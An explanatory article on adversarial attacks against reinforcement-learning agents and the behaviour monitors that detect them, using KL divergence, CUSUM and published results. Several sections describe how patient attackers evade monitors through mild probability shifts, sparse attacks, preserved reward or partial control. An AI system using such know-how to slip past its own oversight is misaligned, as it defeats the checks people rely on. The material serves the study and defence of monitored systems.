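# Adversarial attacks that stay within normal behaviour

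## The agent, the attacker and the defender who watches

An adversarial attack on a decision-making system is deliberate interference that makes the system act badly. The crudest attack forces the worst available action at every step. It does a lot of harm quickly, but whoever is watching soon notices and switches the system off. A more patient attacker forces only actions that the system might have taken anyway, which does less harm per step but lets the attack continue for more steps. Research on this trade-off comes mostly from reinforcement learning and control engineering, where researchers simulate attacks to find out how much a given watcher would miss.

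### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. For example, an agent might run the pump that fills a town's water tank. Once a minute it reads the state (the water level and the current demand), chooses an action (a pump speed) and gets a reward. The reward is a single number, perhaps slightly negative for the electricity used and very negative for an overflow. Then the tank moves to a new state. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action, the problem is a Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical setting.

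The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts for about a third as much if it arrives ten steps later. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the task has no end.

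Many policies are partly random, which helps an attacker avoid detection. If the pump controller picks full speed once in a hundred minutes at a given water level, seeing full speed once is weak evidence of an attack. Seeing it five times in a row is much stronger evidence.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the usual model of a cooperative team, in which all agents act at the same time, each sees only part of the state, and all receive one joint reward. Each agent has a local policy that maps the history of what it has seen and done to its next action. Teammates therefore have to judge an agent's behaviour from their own partial views, and an action that looks odd to them may have been a sensible response to something only that agent could see.

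### Where an attacker can act

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits each time step into four exchanges. The environment enters a state, the victim receives an observation of it, the environment receives the victim's action, and the victim receives a reward. An attacker could tamper with any of the four. Tampering with the state means changing the world itself, as when someone opens a valve on the tank. False rewards do damage mainly during training, when they change the direction in which the policy is updated, as the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. A trained agent no longer adjusts its policy to its rewards, so false rewards have little effect on how it acts. The remaining targets are actions and observations, and in a team of agents, an attacker can also take over one of the members.

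An attacker who replaces actions intercepts commands between the controller and the pump. For example, the controller orders half speed, but the pump receives an order for full speed. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies a case that is hard for the defender. The victim cannot see the substituted action and computes its reward from the action it meant to take, so the reward does not reveal the attack. The only evidence is how the state changes. If the water keeps rising faster than half speed would explain, something has interfered.

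Falsifying observations is less direct. The attacker leaves the pump alone but shows the controller a water level lower than the true one, so the controller follows its policy correctly and overfills the tank. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, carried out such an attack in two stages on a team playing the combat game StarCraft II. They first used reinforcement learning to find which wrong action by one team member would hurt the team most. Then they searched for a change to that member's observations that would make it choose that action. Falsifying this one member's observations cut the team's reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to zero.

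In a team, the attacker can also control one member outright or bring in an agent of its own, like the "traitors" that *CuDA2* (2024) trains to minimise the team's total reward. Such an agent can do harm without looking violent. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Guo and colleagues describe one that learned, in simulated combat, to stay behind its own side while the others fought as usual. Its position affected their decisions enough to get them killed, after which it walked forward and died too. Hanging back for a few seconds is ordinary in a battle, so a monitor that checked only for bizarre moves could easily miss it.

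These entry points overlap (Lin and colleagues attacked a team member through its observations), and the differences between them matter less to a defender. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that teammates can detect an attack on a victim only through its actions, whether the attacker chose those actions directly or induced them with false observations. A monitor that watches actions can therefore cover all three attacks, but it needs to see the actions the victim really takes, which the defender in Russo and Proutiere's setting cannot do.

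### Why detection matters to both sides

Russo and Proutiere doubt that an agent can always be made robust enough to do without a monitor. They prove that an attacker who replaces the agent's actions can lower its discounted return by at most 2γR/(1 − γ)² times the largest shift in next-state probabilities that swapping one action for another can cause. Here γ is the discount factor and R is the largest possible reward. Because the bound does not include the agent's policy, they suggest that the loss depends mostly on the environment, that a robust policy may not exist, and that detection may then be the better course.

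The inference is fairly weak. An upper bound that ignores the policy does not show that all policies suffer equally. This bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and R, it exceeds the largest possible loss unless the gap is below about 0.005. A result from McMahan and colleagues is a stronger reason to want a monitor. They prove that when the attacker can falsify observations, finding even an approximately optimal defensive policy for the victim is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every such problem quickly.

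A defender who notices an attack has options that robustness alone does not provide. The operator can stop the system or switch it to a simple safe mode. A team can expel the compromised member while the others adjust their policies to manage without it. Some responses are automatic. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) defends against backdoors, which are hidden rules planted in a policy that make it misbehave when a trigger appears. Its detector looks for lasting shifts in how often the agent takes each action, and a second component suppresses the harmful actions while the agent keeps running.

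An attacker's total harm is roughly the extra damage per step multiplied by the number of steps before someone intervenes, and that number can be small. Kazari and colleagues simulated a StarCraft scenario in which battles can run to 150 steps. Their monitor caught an attack on actions and an attack on observations in fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. Detection took up a larger part of the episode in a chase game that lasts only 25 steps. The agents in that game have just five actions, and in the opening moves the monitor predicts them to be almost equally likely, so even a blunt attack takes a while to detect.

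Attacks that escape notice tend to be mild. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) tested a later monitor on a simulation in which ten pistons cooperate to move a ball. Without interference, the team earned a reward of 228.6 per episode. The most damaging attack cut that to 83.1, and the monitor told attacked episodes from normal ones almost perfectly. A gentler attack, which only nudged the victim's actions, left the reward at 215.1, and the monitor did little better than guessing. Two attacks on one game are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a patient attacker would look for mild attacks like the second.

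Time can also be a disadvantage for the attacker, who may have to learn the system before deceiving anyone. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an attacker placed between the agent and its environment. It compares how long the attacker must learn before it can mount an undetectable attack with how long the agent must learn before it can detect an attack.

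### Measuring evidence with coins

A monitor can detect an attack faster when each observation provides more evidence of it. This evidence is usually measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Suppose a coin is either fair or bent so that it lands heads 60% of the time, and that it is in fact the bent one. Each flip gives some evidence. Heads is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely from the bent coin as from the fair one, so it counts in favour of "bent" by ln 1.2, or 0.18. Tails is only 0.8 times as likely and counts against by 0.22. Heads comes up more often, so over many flips the evidence creeps upward, by 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.020 per flip. That average is the KL divergence of the bent coin from the fair one. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the general definition, for data that really come from p when the alternative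 is q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so moving from even odds to 100 to 1 takes ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. At 0.020 nats per flip, that requires about 230 flips. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence from a fair coin is 0.37 nats per flip, and 13 flips are enough.

Smaller differences take disproportionately more observations to detect. Telling a coin with a 55% chance of heads from a fair one takes about 920 flips, four times as many as for the 60% coin, although its bias is half as large. Slivkins proves in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) that, for coins close to fair, the number of flips needed grows as one over the square of the difference between them, whatever method is used to analyse the flips.

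The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. If a coin has two heads, each flip gives only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of evidence against the hypothesis that it is fair. If the coin is fair, the first tails rules out the hypothesis that it has two heads, so the divergence is infinite. The divergence is also infinite for an attacker who takes an action that the normal policy never takes, because that action rules out the normal policy.

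Here p describes what the monitor sees under attack, and q what it would see normally. Russo and Proutiere draw on a classical result about detecting changes. If the defender accepts an average of one false alarm every T steps, even the best monitor needs on average about ln(T)/I steps to notice an attack, where I is the KL divergence per step. The result is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, but it implies that an attacker who halves the KL divergence per step goes unnoticed for about twice as long.

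### An example with five actions

In a very small example, the victim is always in the same state and can choose from five actions. The attacker can replace any action with any other, and the monitor sees every action the victim takes. Damage is the reward lost compared with the best action.

| Action | Normal probability | Damage per use | Contribution to normal cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
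| First | 0.60 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 0.04 | 6 | 0.24 |
| Fifth | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 |
| All five | 1.00 | | 0.89 |

Even when no one attacks it, the victim loses 0.89 per step on average. It sometimes takes poor actions, perhaps because it still explores or because the monitor treats different situations as the same state. The attacker can hide the poor actions it causes among these.

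Always taking the fifth action does 10 units of damage per step, 9.11 more than normal, but it is easy to detect. The normal policy takes that action one time in a hundred, so each use gives the defender ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of evidence, as much as 230 flips of the slightly bent coin. If the defender accepts one false alarm in 10,000 steps, the formula predicts about two steps before detection and roughly 18 units of extra damage.

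If the attacker raises the probability of the fifth action only from 0.01 to 0.06 and lowers that of the first from 0.60 to 0.55, the extra damage drops to 0.5 per step and the evidence to about 0.06 nats per step. Detection then takes around 150 steps, even for a monitor that knows exactly which change to look for. By that point the extra damage has reached about 77, four times the total from the stronger attack.

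The most damage an attacker can do without the monitor detecting it is between 0.89 and 10 per step, depending on what the monitor checks. A monitor that inspects each action separately might let a fourth or fifth action pass every time, since the normal policy also produces them, but one that counts actions over a thousand steps would immediately detect that there were too many.

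## How a monitor recognises abnormal actions

At every time step, a behaviour monitor predicts what the agent will do next, scores the action the agent takes, combines that score with earlier ones, and compares the result with a threshold. The predictions come from a behaviour model, a learned estimate of how the agent acts when nobody interferes.

### Learning what to expect

In the monitor that Kazari and colleagues published in 2023, each member of a team watches every other member. The watcher runs a separate recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, for each teammate. The network takes in the watcher's own history of observations and actions and outputs a probability for each action the teammate could take next. The watcher sees the teammate's actions but does not need access to the teammate's observations.

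Kazari and colleagues trained the networks only after the team had finished learning its task, because predictions would have gone out of date while the policies were still changing. They let the trained team play 20,000 episodes without interference and trained the networks to predict its actions. This requires no examples of attacks, so the defender does not have to guess what an attacker will do, but the normal play must cover the situations the team will meet later. The method also needs many networks, because a team of ten has 90 pairs of watcher and teammate.

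### Scoring an action

An obvious score is the logarithm of the action's predicted probability, but that penalises the agent whenever the situation is open. If ten actions are equally likely, each has a log probability of −2.3, although none of them is odd. Kazari and colleagues therefore divide by the probability of the most likely action:

z = ln( p(action taken) / max p )

This is 0 when the agent takes the most likely action and negative otherwise. The normality score c is the average of z over the last w steps, and the watcher raises an alarm when c falls below a threshold. In the example with five actions, the values of z are:

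| Action | Normal probability | z |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Second | 0.25 | −0.88 |
| Third | 0.10 | −1.79 |
| Fourth | 0.04 | −2.71 |
| Fifth | 0.01 | −4.09 |

The score averages about −0.55 under normal behaviour. An attacker who always forces the fifth action pulls the score towards −4.09. An attacker who only raises that action's probability from 0.01 to 0.06, and lowers the first action's probability by the same amount, reduces the average to −0.75.

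The monitor's ability to detect a drop that small depends on the length of its window, the number of steps it averages over. Over 10 steps, the normal score has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so a shift of 0.2 is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Over 100 steps, the standard deviation is 0.08 and the same shift is much easier to detect. But a long window reacts slowly to a strong attack, because the average still includes normal steps from before the attack. With the threshold three standard deviations below normal, an attacker who forces the fifth action every time triggers the 10-step monitor after about three steps and the 100-step monitor after about seven.

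In their StarCraft tests, Kazari and colleagues found that averaging over short windows worked worse. The average over a short window is so noisy that the defender has to set a very low threshold to avoid false alarms, and the average then takes longer to cross that threshold under most attacks. For their main results, they averaged over the whole episode so far.

Another weakness of averaging is that very ordinary actions can offset very odd ones. An agent that takes the first action 87% of the time and the fifth 13% of the time has the normal average score, even though it takes the fifth action thirteen times as often as normal.

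### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, does away with the window. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting industrial processes, and Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the theory that has grown up around it. The monitor keeps a running total W and updates it after each action:

W ← max( 0, W + ln( p₁(action) / p₀(action) ) )

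Here p₀ is the action's probability under normal behaviour, and p₁ is its probability under the attack the defender has in mind. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

Suppose the defender is looking for the mild attack above, which moves five percentage points of probability from the first action to the fifth. W rises by ln 6 ≈ 1.79 each time the fifth action occurs and falls by 0.09 each time the first occurs. The other three actions leave W unchanged. In normal behaviour, the first action occurs about 60 times between one occurrence of the fifth and the next, which is more than enough to bring W back to zero. Under attack, it occurs only about nine times, so W has a net rise of roughly 1 for each occurrence of the fifth action.

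The floor at zero prevents a long period of normal behaviour from delaying detection of a later attack. Without the floor, 1,000 normal steps would lower the total to about −34, and the attack would then take nearly 600 steps to raise it back to zero.

The defender chooses b by deciding how many false alarms are tolerable. Xie and colleagues define the false alarm rate as one divided by the average time to a false alarm, and give b = ln(1/rate) as a close-to-optimal threshold when false alarms are rare. For one false alarm in 10,000 steps, b is 9.2, which the mild attack reaches after about 150 steps. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives the matching guarantee that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b steps. The real average may be longer, so a defender with plenty of normal recordings can measure the real rate and may find that a lower threshold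 is enough.

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the delay before detection grows only in proportion to b, which favours the defender. Making false alarms ten times rarer requires raising b by 2.3, which delays detection of the mild attack by about 39 steps.

Setting b too low can still cause false alarms. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th observation, a change too small to see by eye. CUSUM with b = 2 detected the change 60 observations later. With b = 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112, well before the change.

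A simpler test, the Shewhart chart, compares only the latest observation with a limit. In the five-action example, a limit that flags the fifth action causes a false alarm every 100 steps on average, while a limit that doesn't flag it misses the mild attack completely.

CUSUM requires p₁, which the defender rarely knows. If the attacker moves the five percentage points to the fourth action, a monitor tuned to the fifth will almost never raise an alarm, because the fourth action leaves W unchanged. A defender can run several versions at once, each tuned to a different attack, or apply the test to a score that any attack is likely to change.

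### Results on four team tasks

Kazari and colleagues tested their 2023 monitor on two StarCraft battles, a game of tag in which three hunters chase one prey, and a foraging task in which five agents collect food on a small grid. In each task, the attacker either replaced one team member's actions or falsified its observations, and an alarm from any teammate counted as a detection.

The reported metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the monitor assigns a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen attacked episode than to a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

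| Task | Attack on actions | Attack on observations |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, five against five | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft MMM, ten against ten | 1 | 0.999 |
| Tag | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging | 0.979 | 0.873 |

In StarCraft MMM, the larger battle, the monitor took under 10 steps on average to detect attacks that began with the episode. When attacks began at a random moment in the first half, it took around 20 steps or less on average. The action attack took longer to detect if it started late, because the score then included normal steps from before the attack.

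Detection is slower in tag because the first few steps provide almost no evidence. When the five actions are almost equally likely, as in the opening moves, the ratio inside the logarithm in the formula for z is close to 1, so z is close to 0 whatever the agent does. In StarCraft, a unit has more than ten actions, and the model usually gives some of them a tiny probability. An attacker who ignores the monitor is likely to choose one of those soon.

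### Continuous actions

Many machines' actions vary continuously rather than coming from a fixed list. A robot joint can apply any force within a range, and a robot with several joints applies several forces at once. The defender could divide each range into a few levels, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of forces. With three levels for each of nine forces, the network needs 19,683 outputs, one for each combination.

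The 2025 monitor by Kazari and colleagues predicts a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution instead. For each teammate the network outputs the expected action, how much each component usually varies, and how the components vary together, which takes 54 outputs for nine numbers. The score is again the logarithm of the predicted density at the action taken, divided by its highest value. For a single number such as the speed of a piston, this simplifies to

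z = −½ ( (a − μ) / σ )²

where a is the action, μ the prediction and σ the predicted standard deviation.

If the Gaussian is right, z has an average of −d/2 and a variance of d/2, where d is the number of components in an action. These values do not depend on the situation. The researchers can therefore run CUSUM on z without saying what the attack looks like, since any lasting shift away from −d/2 is suspicious. They keep two running totals:

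C⁻ ← max( 0, C⁻ + (m − z)/s − k )

C⁺ ← max( 0, C⁺ + (z − m)/s − k )

Here m = −d/2, s = √(d/2), and k is a small allowance that stops ordinary noise from building up. C⁻ rises when actions are too far from the prediction, and C⁺ rises when they are too close to it, which might happen if an attacker replaced a naturally variable agent with a very regular one. With a single component and k = 0.05, an action three standard deviations off adds 5.6 to C⁻. An action exactly as predicted adds only 0.66 to C⁺, so it takes a much longer run of such actions to trigger the monitor.

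The average of z on recorded normal behaviour was very close to −d/2 in all four test environments (for example, −2.01 against a predicted −2). Kazari and colleagues take this as support for the Gaussian assumption, but it is weak evidence, because training a network to maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions pushes the average towards −d/2 whatever the shape of the true distribution. Checking the variance as well would be a better test.

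The detection results are stronger evidence. Kazari and colleagues tested the monitor on walking robots that carry a package, the pistons, tag, and a chase with hiding places called World Comm. Against the most damaging attack, its AUC ranged from 0.993 to 0.999 across these environments. The 2023 monitor, adapted by dividing the actions into levels, scored between 0.758 and 0.972. Kazari's monitor detected damaging attacks in fewer than five steps on average, at a very low rate of false alarms. That average excludes episodes in which it missed the attack, so it is not directly comparable with the 2023 figure. With only 500 normal episodes per environment, the tests also cannot measure false alarm rates much below one in 500.

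Much of the success came from modelling how the components of an action vary together. When the researchers treated the components as independent, the AUC against an attacker who acted at random fell from 0.84 to 0.53 in tag and from 0.99 to 0.73 for the walking robots. A walking robot coordinates its legs, so random forces can be abnormal in combination even when each is reasonable on its own.

CUSUM also improved detection. Replacing it with a windowed average cut the AUC for the same random attack on the walking robots from 0.995 to 0.68. But its allowance, k, is hard to set. Doubling k from 0.5 to 1 lowered the AUC for this attack to 0.55, and a defender who has never seen the attack has no obvious way to find the best value.

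Kazari and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that attacks must have very limited impact to get past the monitor. In World Comm, the monitor detected the random attack with an AUC of just 0.677, yet that attack lowered the team's reward by 7.2, about two-thirds of the 10.9 drop caused by the most damaging attack.

### What attacks look like when nothing restrains them

The attackers in most of these tests were trained only to do harm, with no penalty for looking strange, so their behaviour can be very strange. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against simulated humanoid robots that already played well. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial one won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted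 positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Seeing the blocker's posture made the runner lose. When Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's view of its opponent at a typical starting position, the runner won 99% of its games against the same blocker. The attacker had found particular odd positions that the runner's policy handled badly. Opponents that were strange in other ways, moving at random or lying limp, won less than 1% of the time.

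An attacker has to behave less strangely in sumo, where a player who falls loses. The adversary couldn't win by lying down, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, calls this "surprisingly effective". It beat one victim 88% of the time, but it won only 62% and 45% of the time against two others, less often than normal opponents did. The comparison with games where an attacker can lie down is loose because the games differ, but the results fit the idea that limits on behaviour also limit harm.

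A monitor trained on normal blockers would presumably flag one that never gets up as abnormal, but it is less clear that the monitor should raise an alarm. Opponents in a competitive game are free to try new tactics, so unusual behaviour is weaker evidence of tampering there than in a cooperative team, whose members have agreed on how to work together.

The StarCraft traitor in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, which hides behind its team, is less conspicuous. It reduced teams' win rates from at least 97% to between 0 and 6%. But the action attack that Kazari and colleagues tested in 2023 has the same design, and their monitor separated it perfectly from normal play in both StarCraft battles. Presumably, a unit that keeps avoiding the fight gets a low score at step after step, so the monitor soon detects it from the average.

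These tests therefore show how monitors do against careless attackers. An attacker that knows the detector and trains against it is a harder test.

### Monitors that use other evidence

The action distribution divergence detector (AD³) monitors an agent's actions without using the state. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, designed it for agents that play Atari games from screen images, which an attacker can alter slightly. AD³ relies on a trained agent's actions following one another in fairly stable patterns. For example, an agent that has just moved left may be very likely to move left again.

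AD³ first records 12 normal episodes and builds a reference table of how likely each action is to follow each other action. It then uses another 24 normal episodes to measure the usual range of KL divergence between a single episode and that table, and sets the threshold near the top of the range. While the agent runs, AD³ builds a table for the current episode and raises an alarm if the divergence goes far enough above the threshold over a stretch of time. It has to skip the opening of each episode, because a table based on a few dozen actions differs from the reference even when nothing is wrong.

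In the game Pong, AD³ detected all five attacks on all three types of agent without a false alarm. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, it was also perfect for 12 of the 15 combinations of attack and agent. In the worst of the other three, it missed half the attacked episodes. The attacks there sometimes changed only 20–30% of the agent's actions, which left the overall pattern largely intact. In Breakout, the attacked agent lost so quickly that an episode could end after 112 steps, so AD³ had to decide before its table had settled, and it often raised false alarms. Tekgul and Marchal used only ten episodes for each combination. They also chose the settings that gave the best detection scores, which a defender cannot do without examples of the attack.

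*BehaviorGuard*, the 2026 defence against backdoors, examines the probabilities the policy assigns to its actions before it picks one. For each action, it takes the difference between the current probability and the average in clean runs, divides it by the usual spread, and squares the result. The sum over all actions is the drift at that step. The detector for single agents combines the average drift over the whole run with the share of steps that have very unusual drift. It raises an alarm if the combined score exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs. In tests on four Atari games, the AUC was above 0.90.

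The part that corrects actions during play uses a stricter rule and intervenes only after five unusual steps in a row. If each normal step had an independent 5% chance of looking unusual, any given five consecutive steps would all look unusual about three times in ten million. Consecutive steps in a game are not independent, so the true rate must be higher, but the rule still filters out brief flukes.

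Backdoored policies behaved more erratically than clean ones in Atari games but were abnormally regular in simulated sumo, where a clean policy constantly adapts to its opponent. This supports the two-sided test that Kazari and colleagues use, because a monitor that checked only for large deviations could miss the abnormally regular behaviour. *BehaviorGuard* also needs clean runs for comparison and may need new ones whenever the opponents or the policy change. Its tests did not include attackers who try to minimise the drift.

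Other recent monitors examine an agent's internal activations or compare its behaviour with that of its peers. Gleave and colleagues found that their adversarial opponents pushed the activations in the victim's network far from their normal range. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) uses the same kind of signal in a detector that averages the activations of normal agents and flags any agent whose activations are too far from that average. Teammates who can see only each other's actions could not use this method. *BARD-MARL* (2026), designed for teams that control traffic signals, uses observed behaviour. It groups similar states, summarises what each agent does in them, and ranks the agents by how unusual their summaries are.

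### Where monitors fail

An action is most informative to a monitor when a different action was much more likely. When normal behaviour is nearly uniform, as in the opening of tag, no action is much more likely than the others. If an agent chooses uniformly at random from five actions, every choice scores 0, so an attacker could force the most harmful action at every step without lowering the normality score. This is partly a weakness of the score, since counting actions would reveal the repetition. But if the attacker forced a harmful action only occasionally, even counting would take a long time to reveal the attack.

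A poor view of the other agent causes the same problem. Suppose a teammate always turns left when it sees an obstacle on the right, and right when it sees one on the left. A monitor that sees the obstacle can predict the turn with certainty, but one that doesn't can only treat left and right as equally likely, so it cannot detect when an attacker makes the teammate turn the wrong way.

When actions are continuous, a monitor with a poor view can rate an attack as more normal than ordinary behaviour. If it fits a single Gaussian (a bell curve) to left and right turns around an obstacle, the curve peaks in the middle, so driving straight into the obstacle scores as the most normal action. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that their Gaussian model can fail when behaviour has several separate modes, and they suggest a central monitor that can see more than any one agent.

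Agents did little better than guessing when they looked for anomalies in their own observations instead of tracking their teammates' actions. The AUC was 0.61 for the most damaging attack on the walking robots and 0.55 in tag. An attack on one agent affects what the others see, but apparently too faintly and indirectly to help much with detection.

Foraging was the hardest of the 2023 tasks. An attacker trained to evade the monitor could do full damage there while being caught only about a fifth of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have too little in common for them to predict one another, or that the task may require such exact cooperation that the attacker can ruin the result without making one agent do anything very unusual.

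Short episodes limit every method, because the monitor has to gather its evidence before the episode ends. To reach a CUSUM threshold of 9.2 nats within a 25-step game, it needs an average of about 0.37 nats per step, as much as each flip of the coin that lands heads 90% of the time provides. An attack that produces less evidence per step will usually end before the alarm. The defender can lower the threshold, which causes more false alarms, or carry the total over from one episode to the next if the same agent remains under suspicion.

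## What it means for an attack to be hidden

Researchers have used very different conditions to separate hidden attacks from visible ones. Some limit how much the attacker may change, some limit what one particular monitor would notice, and the strictest apply that second limit to every monitor that anyone could build. An attack can easily meet one of these conditions and fail another.

### Small changes and few changes

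In image recognition, an attacker usually tries to alter a picture so slightly that people do not see the difference. The equivalent in a control task is a distance budget. If the agent orders action a, the attacker may substitute only an action ā that satisfies

d(ā, a) ≤ ε

where d measures the distance between two actions. For false observations, the budget applies to the difference between the true state and the reported one.

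A distance budget hides an attack from a defender who compares each signal with a trusted copy and ignores differences below ε. Russo and Proutiere point out that the defender may have no trusted copy, and that the attacker may not know which distance the defender uses. The budget also doesn't account for how the system responds to a change. Suppose an attacker slightly changes a pump's speed, which shifts the next water level by 0.3 cm. If the level is normally distributed around its predicted value with standard deviation σ, a shift of δ gives δ²/2σ² nats of evidence per step. In a turbulent tank with σ = 3 cm, that is 0.005 nats, and a defender who accepts one false alarm in 10,000 steps needs about 1,800 steps to notice the attack. In a calm tank with σ = 0.1 cm, the same change gives 4.5 nats per step, and the defender needs only about two steps.

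Russo and Proutiere tested the point on a simulated stock-keeping problem with uncertain demand. One attack had a distance budget, while the other had a limit on the evidence it produced per step. At settings where both did similar damage, the second attack took about three times as long to detect. They also had to bar the first attack from some actions within its budget, because it could otherwise have produced infinite evidence per step.

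Another approach limits how often the attacker acts. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that a defender is more likely to notice an attacker who alters every observation. Their condition is

b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

where b is 1 at an attacked step and 0 otherwise, L is the length of the episode, and Γ is much smaller than L. To choose the moments, they subtract the probability of the agent's least preferred action from that of its most preferred one, and attack when the difference reaches a threshold β. In Pong, the difference is large when the ball is about to reach the paddle and small when it is far away. Across five Atari games, attacking about a quarter of the steps cost the agent as much reward as attacking all of them.

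In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) object that this rule considers only the current step and gives the attacker no direct control over the number of attacks. Their attackers look further ahead. One predicts the result of each possible interference a few steps later, and another learns from experience when to act. They needed to attack at one step in a driving simulator, two in Pong and Breakout, and fewer than five in four simulated robot tasks.

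An attack that changes only a few actions can still be easy to detect. Lin and colleagues' attacker pushes the agent towards its least preferred action when the agent has a strong preference, which is when a wrong action gives the most evidence to a monitor with access to the policy. If the agent has n actions, the least preferred one has a probability of at most (1 − β)/n at those moments. With six actions and β = 0.9, that is one in 60, so each forced action gives at least 4.1 nats of evidence to a monitor that tests for this attack, and three are enough to exceed the CUSUM threshold of 9.2. If a single forced action can crash a car, the alarm comes too late, but the attack then succeeds because it is fast rather than hidden.

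### Preserved reward

Some defenders check only how well the agent performs, not its individual actions. An attacker can exploit this in safe reinforcement learning, where the agent has a safety cost as well as a reward. The cost measures how badly the agent breaks a rule, such as keeping away from obstacles. The agent is trained to maximise its expected return while keeping its expected total cost within a limit.

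Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, consider an attacker who falsifies such an agent's observations. They call an attack effective if it raises the expected cost, and stealthy if it does not lower the expected return:

V(under attack) − V(normal) ≥ 0

An attacker can make an agent break its safety limit without lowering its return by trying to raise the return. An optimal policy already earns as much as the safety limit allows, so any behaviour that earns more must break the limit. For example, a car rewarded for arriving quickly can outperform its optimal safe policy only by taking too many risks. The attack is guaranteed to work only if the policy is optimal and the attacker can falsify observations enough to raise the return.

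Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to teams. Their attacker falsifies a few members' observations, and the attack counts as stealthy if the team's expected return falls by no more than η, the loss a defender watching the reward would tolerate. In several simulated tasks, their attack raised safety costs more than earlier attacks did, with little loss of team reward.

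Allowing a small loss is realistic, because returns vary by chance. If they follow a bell curve, an attack that lowers the average by half a standard deviation gives the defender an average of 0.125 nats of evidence per episode. A defender who accepts one false alarm in 10,000 episodes needs about 74 episodes to notice the attack.

These conditions require only that the return not fall, so a monitor that also flagged unusually high returns might catch the attack that Liu and colleagues found so effective. The defender could also monitor the safety cost, which an effective attack raises by definition. An attack that preserves the reward is therefore hidden only from someone who does not measure safety during operation, or who measures it too rarely.

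### Partial control

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, study a victim that shares its environment with another agent, which the attacker tries to hijack. The attacker has only partial control. At each step, the hijacked agent follows the hostile policy with probability ε and its normal policy otherwise, so the policy it executes is

π = (1 − ε) π_normal + ε π_hostile

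With ε = 1, the attacker has full control, as in Gleave and colleagues' experiments with the blocker that lay on the ground. An attacker who could take full control may still choose a smaller ε to stay hidden.

The defender they have in mind looks at states, for example in still images of a game, and may not be able to see an agent's private actions. They prove that a small ε keeps the visited states close to normal:

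Σ | d_attack(s) − d_normal(s) | ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the share of time spent in state s, with later steps weighted less by the discount factor γ. The sum cannot exceed 2.

One way to obtain the bound is to compare an attacked run with a normal run that uses the same random draws. The runs are identical until the hostile policy first acts, and the probability that it has acted by step t is at most tε. After that, the runs may be in completely different states, which adds at most 2 to the sum. The discount-weighted average of t is γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying this by ε and 2 gives the bound.

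With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.18, so the states look much the same. With γ = 0.99, it rises to 1.98 and rules out almost nothing. The bound is loose partly because tε overstates the probability for large t. The exact value, 1 − (1 − ε)^t, gives a bound of 2γε/(1 − γ + γε), which is about 1.0 when γ = 0.99. Even so, an attacker who acts once in a hundred steps may change a large share of what happens in a long task.

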